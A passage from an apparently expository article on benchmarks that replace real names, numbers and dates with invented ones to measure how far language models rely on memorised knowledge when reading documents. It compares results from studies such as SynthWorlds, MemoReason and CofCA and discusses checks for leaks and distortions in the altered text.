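| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 45.3 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 17.8 |
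| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 43.6 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 45.4 | 28.5 | 16.9 |

The text added 9 to 14 points with invented names but less than 6 with real ones, so it narrowed the gap for every model. A sizeable gap remained because the text only covers the target and the pages the model has opened. A model that knows Hinton worked in Toronto and Reynolds is Canadian can also plan a route through pages it hasn't opened yet.

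The models' written reasoning shows signs of such planning. On the way to the Brussels metropolitan area, one model noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page so far had mentioned Belgium. In 48% of its steps with links only, GPT-5-mini named at least one entity it hadn't yet come across, and Gemini did so in 60%. With the text, the rates dropped to 35% and 15%. Part of that drop is automatic, because a page's text introduces more entities, so fewer count as unseen. The rates are also a poor guide to how much memory helped, since Gemini's fell much further than GPT-5-mini's but its gap narrowed less.

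### Using the gap to compare training methods

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) used 500 of the question pairs to test whether training can make a model depend less on memory. The researchers trained small models to search, rewarding them for correct answers. The training documents described 1,000 fictional people, and the training questions were like "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?"

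| Model | Before, real | Before, invented | Gap | After, real | After, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 39.1 | 40.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 26.7 | 18.3 | 8.4 |

The gap closed for the two Qwen models but not for Llama and Phi. Each score has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so the small changes for Llama and Phi could be due to chance.

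In one pair of runs, Qwen2.5-3B scored 37.6 with real names after training on questions about Wikipedia, and 35.9 after training on the fictional people. On the invented version, the scores were 25.1 and 34.8. Testing with real names alone would have made the model trained on Wikipedia questions look slightly better, although it did almost 10 points worse on unfamiliar material. Both models used the same retriever but wrote their own search queries, so the difference may come from searching as much as from reading.

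### Differences that the matching leaves

The two worlds differ in how informative their names are, as well as in how much a model's memory can help. Many real names describe what they refer to. Anyone can tell from its name what the Locus Award for Best Short Story is for, but not from the name of its invented counterpart, "Echoes of Words". The renaming program preserves the overlap when one name contains another, as with Toronto and its university, but it doesn't preserve ordinary descriptive words. Losing those words makes searching and navigation harder, even for a reader who has never heard of the award. Part of the knowledge advantage gap therefore comes from informative names rather than memory.

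The shifted dates can also look strange. Quor, for example, has already received an award in 2043. A model might treat the text as fiction or reject the date as a mistake.

Both collections consist of machine-written articles based on lists of facts, and they read that way. The article on Mumbai, for example, begins by calling it "a large urban centre on the continent Asia". Results could differ for contracts, news stories or anything else with an argument or a plot, and testing those would mean replacing names in existing text, as MemoReason does. Gu and colleagues also drew on only one knowledge base and acknowledge that a different choice of facts or tasks might change the outcome. The paper gives two different figures for the number of documents, 6,290 and 6,920.

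## Comparing the same document under real and invented names

*MemoReason*, which Zineddine Tighidet and colleagues published in September 2026, takes human-written articles about real subjects and replaces their names, numbers and dates, so that a tester can ask the same questions about both versions. All nine models did worse with the invented names, even when they had every document they needed. This conflicts with SynthWorlds, where invented names did no harm under the same condition.

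### From an article to ten invented versions

MemoReason has 100 documents. Most are the introductions of Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo program, and some are news reports about attacks. The construction has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the names, numbers and dates in a document, drafts rules for replacing them, and writes 12 questions with answers.
2. People check all of this and correct it. Fifteen annotators spent about 200 hours on the job, or two hours per document, and changed almost half of the questions and answers.
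3. Claude Opus 4.6 invents names of the right type, and the researchers discard any that turn up on Wikipedia or in a web search.
4. A solver, which is a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of equations and limits, picks new numbers and dates.
5. The software puts the new names and values into the text, the questions and the answers. It does this ten times per document with different replacements, which gives 12,000 invented question-and-answer pairs.

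A later audit still found 15 faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at the time, which the researchers then fixed.

Every marked item belongs to one of 14 types: people, places, events, products, awards, laws, numbers, times and six kinds of organization. An item can have several forms that must change together. If France becomes an invented country, "French" has to become the matching adjective, and if a man becomes a woman, "he" has to become "she".

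Replacing each name with an invented one of the same type keeps the text understandable. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered location labels in a question about solar eclipses. The model could no longer tell which body was which, and several answer options became partly plausible. Invented names of the right type avoid some of this confusion, but the eclipse question would still fail, because answering it requires knowing what the Earth and the Sun are. MemoReason's questions are about the document, so a reader can answer them without having heard of anything in it.

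### Working through one rule

One document mentions fourteen casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died. The rule for this passage is

casualties = injured + dead

If the solver picks 7 injured and 4 dead, the total has to be 11, which the software writes as "eleven" because the original number was also in words. Without the rule, the total might have been sixteen, and a question about the number of casualties would have two defensible answers, sixteen from the text and eleven from adding up the parts.

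Other rules keep events in their original order and make sure a number before a plural noun is at least 2. New values must also stay fairly close to the old ones, so that someone who lived to 80 doesn't reach 800.

Where necessary, the template stores answers as formulas. For example, the answer to "How many more people were injured than died?" is stored as *injured − dead*, which gives 4 in the original and 3 in the new version. A tester who copies this method should also require the new answer to differ from the old one. If a new version had 8 injured and 4 dead, the text would be consistent but the answer would still be 4, so a model that recited the original answer would be marked correct.

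### Why the questions come in three groups

The 12 questions for each document combine four kinds of task with three kinds of answer. *Extractive* questions ask for something the text states outright. *Arithmetic* and *temporal* questions require calculations with numbers or dates, and *inference* questions cover all other reasoning. The table illustrates the three kinds of answer with made-up questions about the casualties.

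| Answer in the invented version | Question | Real version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | How many more people were injured than died? | 4 | 3 |
| Stays the same | Were more people injured than killed? | Yes | Yes |
| Missing from the text | How many of the injured were children? | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

Memory affects the three groups of questions differently, so averaging their scores can hide an effect. Remembering the real event helps with the first question only in the real version. The remembered answer to the second question is right in both versions, so a lower score on the invented one can't be due to an outdated memory. On the third question, memory is a handicap in the real version, because a model may give the number of injured children it remembers instead of answering that the text doesn't mention it.

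### Results for nine models

In the table below, "reasoning" covers arithmetic, temporal and inference questions. The last column includes only reasoning questions whose answers change, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Real names | Invented names | Drop on all questions | Drop on reasoning questions with new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.4 | 7.8 (5.0 to 10.8) |
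| gpt-oss-120b | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.4 | 8.0 (4.7 to 11.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 3.0 | 6.6 (3.1 to 10.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.1 | 7.0 (3.8 to 10.2) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.7 | 6.5 (3.2 to 9.9) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.3 | 6.5 (2.9 to 10.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.4 | 6.6 (2.8 to 10.4) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.3 | 8.1 (3.8 to 12.4) |
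| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.8 | 7.8 (2.9 to 12.6) |

None of the intervals in the last column includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these drops. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by the size of their drops.

The overall drops look more varied, from 1.3 to 5.3 points, but most of that variation comes from the other two groups of questions. Averaging the published results for the four kinds of task gives these changes, in points:

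| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Answer is missing | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.7 | −1.7 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −6.0 | −0.4 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.4 | −4.6 | +3.5 | −2.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | −8.4 | −2.8 | −4.7 | −5.3 |

Gemma appears to be the least affected model overall, but it loses nearly as much as Claude when the answers change. It makes up for part of the loss by recognizing more often that an answer is missing, perhaps because it has no memories to fill the gap. Four of the nine models got worse at recognizing missing answers, so this improvement isn't a general pattern.

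A drop of a few points can also mean many more mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on both versions, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, the largest proportional increase of the nine models. That rise is a net figure; by my calculation from the paper's figures, the replacement turned about 5.3% of Claude's answers from right to wrong and 1.9% from wrong to right.

The largest drop for any single kind of question was 15.7 points (interval 6.5 to 24.8), for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 100 inference questions with new answers. As the most extreme of 108 such results, it probably overstates the real effect. Still, when the answers changed, eight of the nine models dropped more on inference questions than on the other three kinds of task. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic problems follow patterns common in training data, while inference questions are too varied for that,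 but they didn't test this explanation.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark about mock politeness, reports a similar result for a very different kind of text, scenes of dialogue. The researchers changed only the characters' names in 508 multiple-choice questions, leaving the correct options the same. Four models, including Qwen3.8-Max, lost 3.5 to 9.7 points, averaged over two sets of new names. A fifth model, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its score.

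### What the low shortcut rate rules out

One possible cause of the drop is that a model recognizes the disguised article and repeats the original answer. To check, Tighidet and colleagues introduced the *shortcut rate*, which is meant to be the share of wrong answers that repeat the original one. On reasoning questions with new answers, this rate was between 1.0% and 3.2%.

The true share could be higher, because the researchers seem to have calculated the share for each question and then averaged over all questions, counting a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. An appendix describes this method for a follow-up test, but the main results also fit it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 1.0% on extractive questions, where it gave 41 wrong answers, and a single repeated answer out of 41 would already be 2.4%.

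The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how many wrong answers repeated the original answer. Claude's rate of 2.0% on 300 reasoning questions amounts to about six questions' worth of repeats. Each question has ten invented versions, so between 6 and 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers (2% to 19%) could have been repeats. For the other eight models, the upper limit is 15% or less. The paper's main conclusion therefore still holds, since most of the wrong answers differed from the original answer.

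But a low shortcut rate with invented names doesn't show that models read the real articles. A model could answer every question about Marie Curie from memory, try to answer the ones about Irena Valtosk from the text, and still have a shortcut rate of zero, because nothing in the invented text would lead it to answer "Warsaw".

The follow-up test made it easier for models to rely on memory by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. What a model remembered about a named event could then contradict the text. The shortcut rate on reasoning questions was still only 1.95% to 3.22% for the four models tested. But this test has the same averaging problem, so the true share for Claude could be anywhere from about 3% to 28%, which makes the result less conclusive than the low rates suggest.

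The shortcut rate also misses answers that come only partly from memory. Suppose the text keeps the real name of the attack but now gives 7 injured and 4 dead. A model takes the 7 from the text but remembers that 5 people died, so it answers that 2 more people were injured than died. The right answer is 3 and the original answer was 4, so the 2 is counted as an ordinary mistake, even though memory caused it. Such mixed answers may well be more common than fully memorized ones, because a model is more likely to have memorized the number of deaths than the difference between injuries and deaths.

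The paper reports no closed-book scores either. The subjects are famous, but without those scores we can't tell how many of the original answers each model could have given from memory.

### Replacing only some of the entities

The researchers also made versions in which they replaced a random 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the entities. An article about the Apollo program with half its entities replaced might keep Neil Armstrong's name but change the year he landed on the Moon. The text then contains both unfamiliar names and claims that contradict what the model learned in training.

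Seven models took these tests. For six of them, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the entities were new, and it recovered by 0.42 to 0.87 points at full replacement. For the seventh, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, it stayed almost flat. Here are the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Share of entities replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.67% |
| 80% | 91.88% |
| All | 92.30% |

The recovery is small, and the researchers didn't show that it is more than chance, though it makes sense if conflicts disappear once no real entities are left. Claude lost 3.8 points at its lowest score and 3.4 at full replacement, so conflict with memory seems to have added very little to the loss, which fits with the low shortcut rates.

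### More reasoning, and more familiar names

Models that reason before answering did better on both versions, but the gap between the versions remained. On reasoning questions, Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, outscored Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which answers directly, by 15.0 points with real names and 12.6 points with invented ones. The two models had different training, so the written reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

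A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b, which lets the user set how much effort it puts into reasoning:

| Effort | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 (1.44 to 4.77) |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 (2.89 to 5.86) |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 (2.80 to 5.98) |

Medium effort gave the best results for both versions. The gap was slightly larger at medium and high effort than at low effort, but those differences could be due to chance. The main results for the gpt-oss models come from low effort, so they don't show the models at their best. For two other models, raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, barely changed the gap.

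Tighidet and colleagues found no sign that replacing names caused a larger drop in documents with more familiar names, a pattern one might expect if memory causes the drop. They tested Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is open to searches, and counted how often each document's names appeared in that data. The correlation between a document's average count and the size of its drop was −0.10, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.03.

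This is only weak evidence against memory as the cause. An average count depends mostly on the most common name in the document, such as "United States", and a model can see a name millions of times without learning the fact in question. Still, the result leaves open the possibility that invented names make a text harder to read for reasons unrelated to what the model remembers.

### Why SynthWorlds points the other way

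Two models took both tests. The table compares their MemoReason scores with their SynthWorlds scores when Gu and colleagues supplied all the necessary documents.

| Model | SynthWorlds, real | SynthWorlds, invented | Change | MemoReason, real | MemoReason, invented | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.4 | 76.7 | +10.3 | 90.8 | 87.7 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.6 | 82.8 | +9.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 | −3.4 |

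The two benchmarks score answers differently, so only the direction of the change is comparable. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because the confidence intervals for the real and invented versions of SynthWorlds don't overlap for either model. The benchmarks differ in at least five ways that might matter:

| Difference | MemoReason | SynthWorlds | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
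| Text | People wrote about real subjects, and software put in the invented names | A model wrote about invented subjects and then put in the real names | No |
| Questions | Four kinds of task about one document | Chains of two to four facts across ten documents | Partly |
| Numbers and dates | New values for all of them | Dates 39 years later, most other figures left out | Partly, but on other models |
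| Style of invented names | Unlike existing names, such as "Velanthor" | Often made of familiar words, such as "The Literary Lantern" | No |
| Scoring | Exact match, with a language model judging the rest | Word overlap with the expected answer | No |

The first difference seems particularly suspicious to me because the version made second scored lower in both benchmarks. Putting new names into a finished text can leave small flaws, like the leftover "Arathon" in the real version of SynthWorlds. In MemoReason, such flaws would be in the invented version. A tester could measure their effect on scores with a control like the alias swaps of Longpre and colleagues.

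The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. MemoReason's largest drops were on inference questions about a single document, and SynthWorlds has no equivalent questions. But the gpt-oss models also lost 7 to 8 points on MemoReason's extractive questions with new answers, where they only had to find a fact in the text.

The choice of questions could still matter, because memory might interfere with some of them in the real version. One example from Gu and colleagues depends on "the winner of Matteucci Medal", by which they mean the physicist Philipp Lenard. Many people have won that medal, including Marie Curie, so a model that has memorized other winners has more wrong candidates to choose from than one that only has the documents. With invented names, the only winners are those in the documents. MemoReason's questions stay within one article, which probably leaves less room for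 such confusion.

The evidence on numbers and dates is mixed. Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on the 400 questions whose answers stay the same, replacing either only the names or only the numbers and dates. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points with new names and 0.6 with new numbers and dates, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 1.7 and 4.5 points respectively. Neither change had a clear effect on Olmo-3-7B-Think. New numbers and dates might therefore explain some of the drop for Qwen but hardly any for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The researchers didn't run this test on the gpt-oss models, the only ones with results on both benchmarks.

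Scoring would be the easiest explanation to check. Real things often have several names. Another SynthWorlds example asks for the employer of the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, and the expected answer is "Russian Academy of Sciences". A model might answer from memory with the historical name, "St. Petersburg Academy", which shares only one word with the expected answer and loses most of the credit. An invented institution has only the name used in the documents. Anyone with the models' saved answers could have a judge regrade them to see how much of the 9- to 10-point difference remains.

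Until someone runs such checks, neither benchmark shows whether invented names generally make documents harder to use. Testers should measure the effect on their own texts and questions.

### An earlier comparison with different questions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, had already reported a large drop in accuracy with invented content. They asked 900 multi-step questions from three existing sets based on Wikipedia, and 900 new multi-step questions about 300 other Wikipedia passages that they had rewritten with invented facts. GPT-4 matched the expected answer exactly on 69.9% of the questions from HotpotQA, one of the existing sets, but on 53.1% of the new two-step questions.

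As with AnonyRAG and RepLiQA, the two halves have different passages and questions, so these figures can't show whether invented names cause a drop. GPT-4 scored 57.3% on MuSiQue, another of the existing sets, so the drop is either 17 points or 4, depending on which real set is the baseline. The new questions could simply be harder than those from HotpotQA, as Tighidet and colleagues point out.

Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison on another 300 passages, all from HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored 71.4% with the original passages and 65.6% after a language model had replaced names and other key words. Translating the altered passages into Chinese and back, to change their sentence structure, lowered the score further, to 63.5%.

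This comparison at least starts from the same passages, but the first step changed much more than names. In one example, "made his directing debut" became "commenced his helming genesis." The researchers also wrote new questions for the altered passages. The drop of almost six points could come from unfamiliar names, odd wording, harder questions or some combination. And because the new questions have no counterparts in the original set, a wrong answer can't be checked against an original answer for signs of memory.

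## Checking that the altered text hides the original and stays as hard

The gap between a model's real-name and invented-name scores measures memory only if the model doesn't recognize the original text despite the new names, and the new names don't make the text harder to read. Model A from the earlier examples (*m* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8) scores 92% with real names and should score 80% with invented ones. The table shows what happens when one or both conditions fail.

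| What goes wrong | Score with invented names | Apparent help from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 12 points |
| The model recognizes half of the originals, and what it remembers is still right | 86% | 6 points |
| The new names lower its reading rate to 75% | 75% | 17 points |
| It recognizes half of the originals, and its reading rate drops to 71% | 80% | 12 points |

In the last row, the two faults cancel and the result looks perfect, so a tester has to check for each fault separately.

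### How the original shows through

The simplest leak is a name the software missed. *Knowledgeless Language Models* gives a masked example about "the actor who played Jack in Titanic", in which a marker replaces Los Angeles but the names of the film and the character remain. Any model that knows the film can name the actor. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) examines the trouble that language models used to find names have with ones that could also belong to a place or an organization.

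Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name, as in the Nobel Prize example, and so can dates. In another example from *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the masked evidence still gives the years of PERSON861's presidency as 1923–1929, which fits only Calvin Coolidge. The researchers left dates and numbers unmasked to keep the text understandable.

Names linked to the original, such as a company's products, are harder to catch. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah". A headline about Blahblahblah's new iPhone would still identify Apple, so they also looked up and replaced as many as 20 products and services for each company. But one of their printed examples replaces Microsoft and Xbox and still mentions *Halo Infinite*,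 a Microsoft game.

If a model recognizes the original behind the altered text, the effect on its score depends on whether the answer was changed. Suppose a document says that Irena Valtosk received her doctorate in 1903, the year Marie Curie received hers. A model that recognizes Curie can give the date from memory, but not where Valtosk grew up, because the document replaces "Warsaw" with "Dremmova". If the tester has also changed 1903 to 1911, recognizing Curie creates a knowledge conflict and may lower the score.

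### How often models recognize a masked subject

Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, hid people's names in Wikipedia biographies and gave models the first 1,000 characters. GPT-4 identified 71% of the people and GPT-3.5 identified 52%. The scoring was generous, since each model had five guesses and had to match only part of the name, so "Max Orwell" would count as correct for George Orwell.

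The results were very different for Swiss court rulings, where the models identified one person across all 7,673. However, the researchers tried GPT-4 on only 50 of these, and it declined to guess, so this is weak evidence about what it could have worked out. When they let GPT-4 use a searchable collection of news articles, it identified the person in five of seven rulings that they had already solved by hand. A masked benchmark for RAG can fail in the same way if its collection also contains unmasked documents about the same subjects.

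Hiding more than names helps, but a model can often still identify the original. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, the finance researchers Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind CofCA) used transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. After software replaced names, places, numbers and dates with markers, GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies. The researchers then tried *entity neutering*, a method from the economist William Mullins and his coauthors. One model masks the text and another tries to identify the company. If the second model succeeds, the first paraphrases the text, and the cycle repeats. After up to three rounds, GPT-4o-mini could name only 9% of the companies.

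Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, used the same approach on calls by seven giant technology companies. GPT-4o named the right company more than 85% of the time for each of the seven, and every time for Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, along with the correct quarter and year, from a transcript full of phrases like "number b%".

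These results may be compatible. The 9% is an average that includes many little-known companies, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to rewrite the text and to run the final identification test. A stronger model might have identified more of the companies. Placeholder benchmarks tend to use famous subjects, because models remember a lot about them, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for these benchmarks.

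Newer models recognize companies in short news summaries too. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed company names, people, dates and price moves from 400 summaries, then asked models to pick the company from four candidates in the same sector and of similar size. Commercial models were right 62–74% of the time, and an open-weight model was right 32% of the time.

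The right baseline is 28%, not 25%, because a model could guess based on how often each company is in the news. Such a guess would have been right 36% of the time if the wrong candidates had been chosen at random. If a model recognizes a share *k* of the companies and guesses the rest at the baseline rate, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.28. The commercial models' results would then mean that they recognized between 47% and 64% of the companies.

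A model can recognize a subject without remembering the answer. For example, restoring the real company names did not improve the stock predictions of the model that was best at recognizing companies. But a model is much more likely to remember where Marie Curie grew up than how a particular share price moved on a given day.

### Checks for recognition

Each of these checks can reveal a leak that the others miss:

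1. **Ask the altered question without the document.** The score should be no better than guessing, as it was for the invented questions in SynthWorlds. A higher score means that the question itself gives the subject away or that the model has already learned the altered answers. As with AnonyRAG, this check can't detect clues in the document.
2. **Supply the altered document and ask who or what it is really about.** The prompt should explain that the names are false and require a guess, because a refusal tells the tester nothing. A multiple-choice version can reveal partial recognition. The strongest model in the comparison should take this test, since a text that fools a weaker one may not fool it.
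3. **Delete the answer from the altered document and ask the question again.** If the model still answers correctly more often than guessing would allow, it has probably recognized the subject and remembered the fact. For answers that the tester has changed, the thing to count is how often the model gives the original one.

When a text fails, the tester can replace the details that identify its subject with vaguer ones. "The 44th president" can become "a former president", and Nobel Prizes in two sciences can become "two major awards". In one of the transcripts from Wu and colleagues, "SEC" became "the regulatory body". If a question depends on a detail, it is better to replace that detail with a different specific one and change any other figures that have to match, as in MemoReason's rules.

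A model may still rely on memory even when the altered text passes these checks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model's failure to name a company shows only that one way of retrieving the memory failed, and a different prompt might succeed. A model may also use what it knows about an industry or a period without identifying the company.

### When the new text is harder to read

Replacement can damage a text in several ways:

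| Damage | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The name no longer shows what kind of thing it refers to | "@entity1 overtook @entity2" could be about runners or companies | Use invented names, or include the type in the marker |
| One person gets two names | "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" become different markers | Group the mentions before replacing them |
| Pronouns or places no longer fit | Irena Valtosk returns to "his" laboratory | Change every dependent word together |
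| Dates become impossible | A writer has already won a prize in 2043 | Keep the new dates in the past and in order |
| Ordinary words disappear | "Today" and "annual" become DATE_1 and DATE_2 | Read through the list of replacements |
| Names break into more pieces | "Dremmova" may take several tokens where "Warsaw" takes one | Choose names that take a similar number of tokens |

An early study tried to separate the cost of unfamiliar names from the loss of memory. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, replaced the answer's name throughout each passage with one of three kinds of new name. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for BERT, a Google language model from 2018:

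| Names in the passage | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 60.0 | 73.4 |
| Other answers from the same test | 78.7 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Names from public databases | 78.8 | 54.9 | 50.4 |
| Random letters | 76.9 | 49.5 | 25.4 |

All three replacements make the model's knowledge of the original entity useless, but names from the same test are still the sort of name that appeared in its training data. On TriviaQA, the first replacement lowered the score by 14 points, and switching from that to random letters lowered it by another 34. On SQuAD, the same two steps lowered the score by about 2 points each.

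Yan and colleagues suggest that poor training passages are the cause, as in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues. TriviaQA's passages often lack evidence for the answer, so a model may learn to associate certain names with certain questions instead of using the passage.

The choice of names also affected accuracy. With database names, BERT lost 36 points on TriviaQA when the answer was a city, state or country, and 19 when it was a person. Giving the people Chinese names instead of American ones lowered accuracy by another 10 points. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced names in SQuAD with African ones and found people's names especially difficult, so place names aren't always the hardest.

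These models were small and had trained on the same question sets, so current models would probably lose less. In SynthWorlds, the models from 2025 did no worse with invented names when they had all the documents. Still, comparing familiar and unfamiliar replacements takes little effort and works with any model.

### Information that disappears with the names

Masking can also remove information that a careful reader would use. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This is a bad sign for a struggling retailer but may be a good one for a profitable technology company. After masking, both cases read "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

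They measured the loss by asking GPT-4o-mini how likely each company's credit rating was to fall in the next year. All the transcripts in the main test came from after the model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have remembered what happened. With unaltered transcripts, a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's estimate went with a 6.1-point rise in the actual chance of a downgrade. The rise was 4.7 points with markers and 4.9 with entity neutering. Leaving in the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered more of the loss than leaving in the places.

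Unnatural text explains only part of this loss. A model that reads a real company's name can also use what it learned about that company before the cutoff, which is useful to an investor but is what a placeholder test tries to exclude. Background knowledge can also hurt performance. Glasserman and Lin found that, for headlines from the period covered by GPT-3.5's training, trades based on its reading of masked headlines earned more than trades based on the originals. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of the companies had interfered with its reading of the headlines. The effect was strongest for large companies, which the model presumably knew the most about.

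### The renaming control

To isolate the cost of renaming, a tester can rename entities that the model never knew. Memory can't help with either version, so any drop must come from the renaming itself. Here is how this would work for model A if new names cost it 3 points:

| Documents | Before renaming | After renaming | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| About entities the model knows | 92% | 77% | 15 points |
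| About entities the model doesn't know | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

Subtracting the second drop from the first leaves 12 points, which is what memory really contributed.

Unpublished company documents or newly written stories would be suitable, provided their original names are ordinary. The tester should use a closed-book test to confirm that the model can't answer the questions without the text. Both sets should be renamed with the same software and the same style of new name, and matched for length, number of names and type of question. Otherwise, renaming may hurt the model's performance more in one set than in the other.

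The control also needs many questions. If each set has 1,000, and renaming changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of them, each drop has a standard error of about 1 point. The difference between the two drops then has a 95% margin of error of nearly 3 points. That is precise enough to detect a 12-point effect, but not effects as small as most of the overall drops in MemoReason.

Neither MemoReason nor SynthWorlds includes this control, which might explain why their results disagree.

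### Training models on masked text

*Knowledgeless Language Models* compares each model trained on masked text with one trained on the same text with the real names. The table shows average scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the share of masked names increases.

| Share of detected names masked in training | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| 50% | 20.9 | 44.5 |
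| 75% | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 48.1 |

The models remembered almost nothing, even though the masking missed some names and left dates and descriptions in place. Models this small seem to link facts mainly to names. Masking has to start early, though. Training an ordinary model further on masked text only lowered its score without documents from 34.1 to 28.5.

The models trained on masked text were also better at using documents. With passages from a keyword search, they scored 63.4 on TriviaQA and 44.9 on Natural Questions, while ordinary models scored 52.8 and 35.7. This suggests that a model that has less to memorize relies more on the text it is given.

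Part of the gain may have come from markers being easier to copy than full names, just as masking made WikiHop easier for BiDAF. The models trained on markers also took the tests with markers, each of which was a single token for them, and software put the real names back into their answers afterwards.

In one relevant experiment, the researchers gave a model trained on markers the same test questions with real names. Its score on FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, dropped from 93.8 to 89.6, while its average on three commonsense tests barely changed. They report no such result for TriviaQA. The figures also don't fit the main results very well. For example, the model scored about 70 on CommonsenseQA here, but no model in the main results scored above 48.3.

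A placeholder benchmark does the reverse, giving markers to a model trained on real names, and the paper doesn't test that. The FEVER result suggests that an unfamiliar format can lower scores by a few points, but the drop for an ordinary model could be larger or smaller. A tester would need the renaming control to measure the drop.

### How much to replace

Replacing more of the text hides more of the original but makes the text less natural. The method matters too. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, software that inserted markers replaced about 19% of the text and still left 67% of the companies recognizable. With entity neutering, placeholders made up about 12% of the text and only 9% of the companies were recognizable. The two percentages of text aren't strictly comparable, because neutering also rewrites sentences. Both methods lost about the same amount of useful information.

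In *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) try to choose replacements more carefully. They want to protect private information in RAG systems, where replacing every name makes documents harder to find and answers worse. For each name, their program estimates how much masking it would reduce the privacy risk and change the document's meaning, and how closely the name relates to the topic. It then replaces the names that pose the most risk and matter least to the content. Search still became up to 35% worse at finding the right documents.

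Selective replacement works better for protecting privacy than for testing whether a model can read without relying on memory. The names that matter most to a document's content are often the ones the model learned most about in training, and leaving them in would mix unfamiliar names with real ones, as in MemoReason's partly replaced versions. A tester should therefore replace all the names, then change or make vaguer only the dates, figures and descriptions that help a model identify the subject. After each round, the tester can ask a strong model to name the subject again, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

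### How a published set ages

Drawing new names or values makes the published answers useless to a model that has memorized them, but the model may also have learned the rest of the document, including which sentence contains the answer to each question. If each altered document was published alongside its original, the model may have learned which real subject belongs to which altered document, and could then recognize Marie Curie, for example, under any new name.

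Replacing the substitute values with new ones can also cause errors, because a model may remember the old substitutes. For example, if the published version of the passage says Curie grew up in Lisbon and the tester changes this to Oslo, a model trained on the published version may answer "Lisbon", which is neither the original answer nor the new substitute. Unless the tester keeps a list of old values and counts them separately, this memory error will look like a reading error.

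A tester can estimate how much a set has aged by comparing three versions. These scores are made up:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Published documents with published values | 88% |
| Published documents with new values | 83% |
| Unpublished documents with new values | 80% |

Here the model gains 5 points from having memorized the answers and 3 from knowing the documents. This assumes the unpublished documents are equally difficult. The tester can check this with a model released before the benchmark, which should score about the same on all three.

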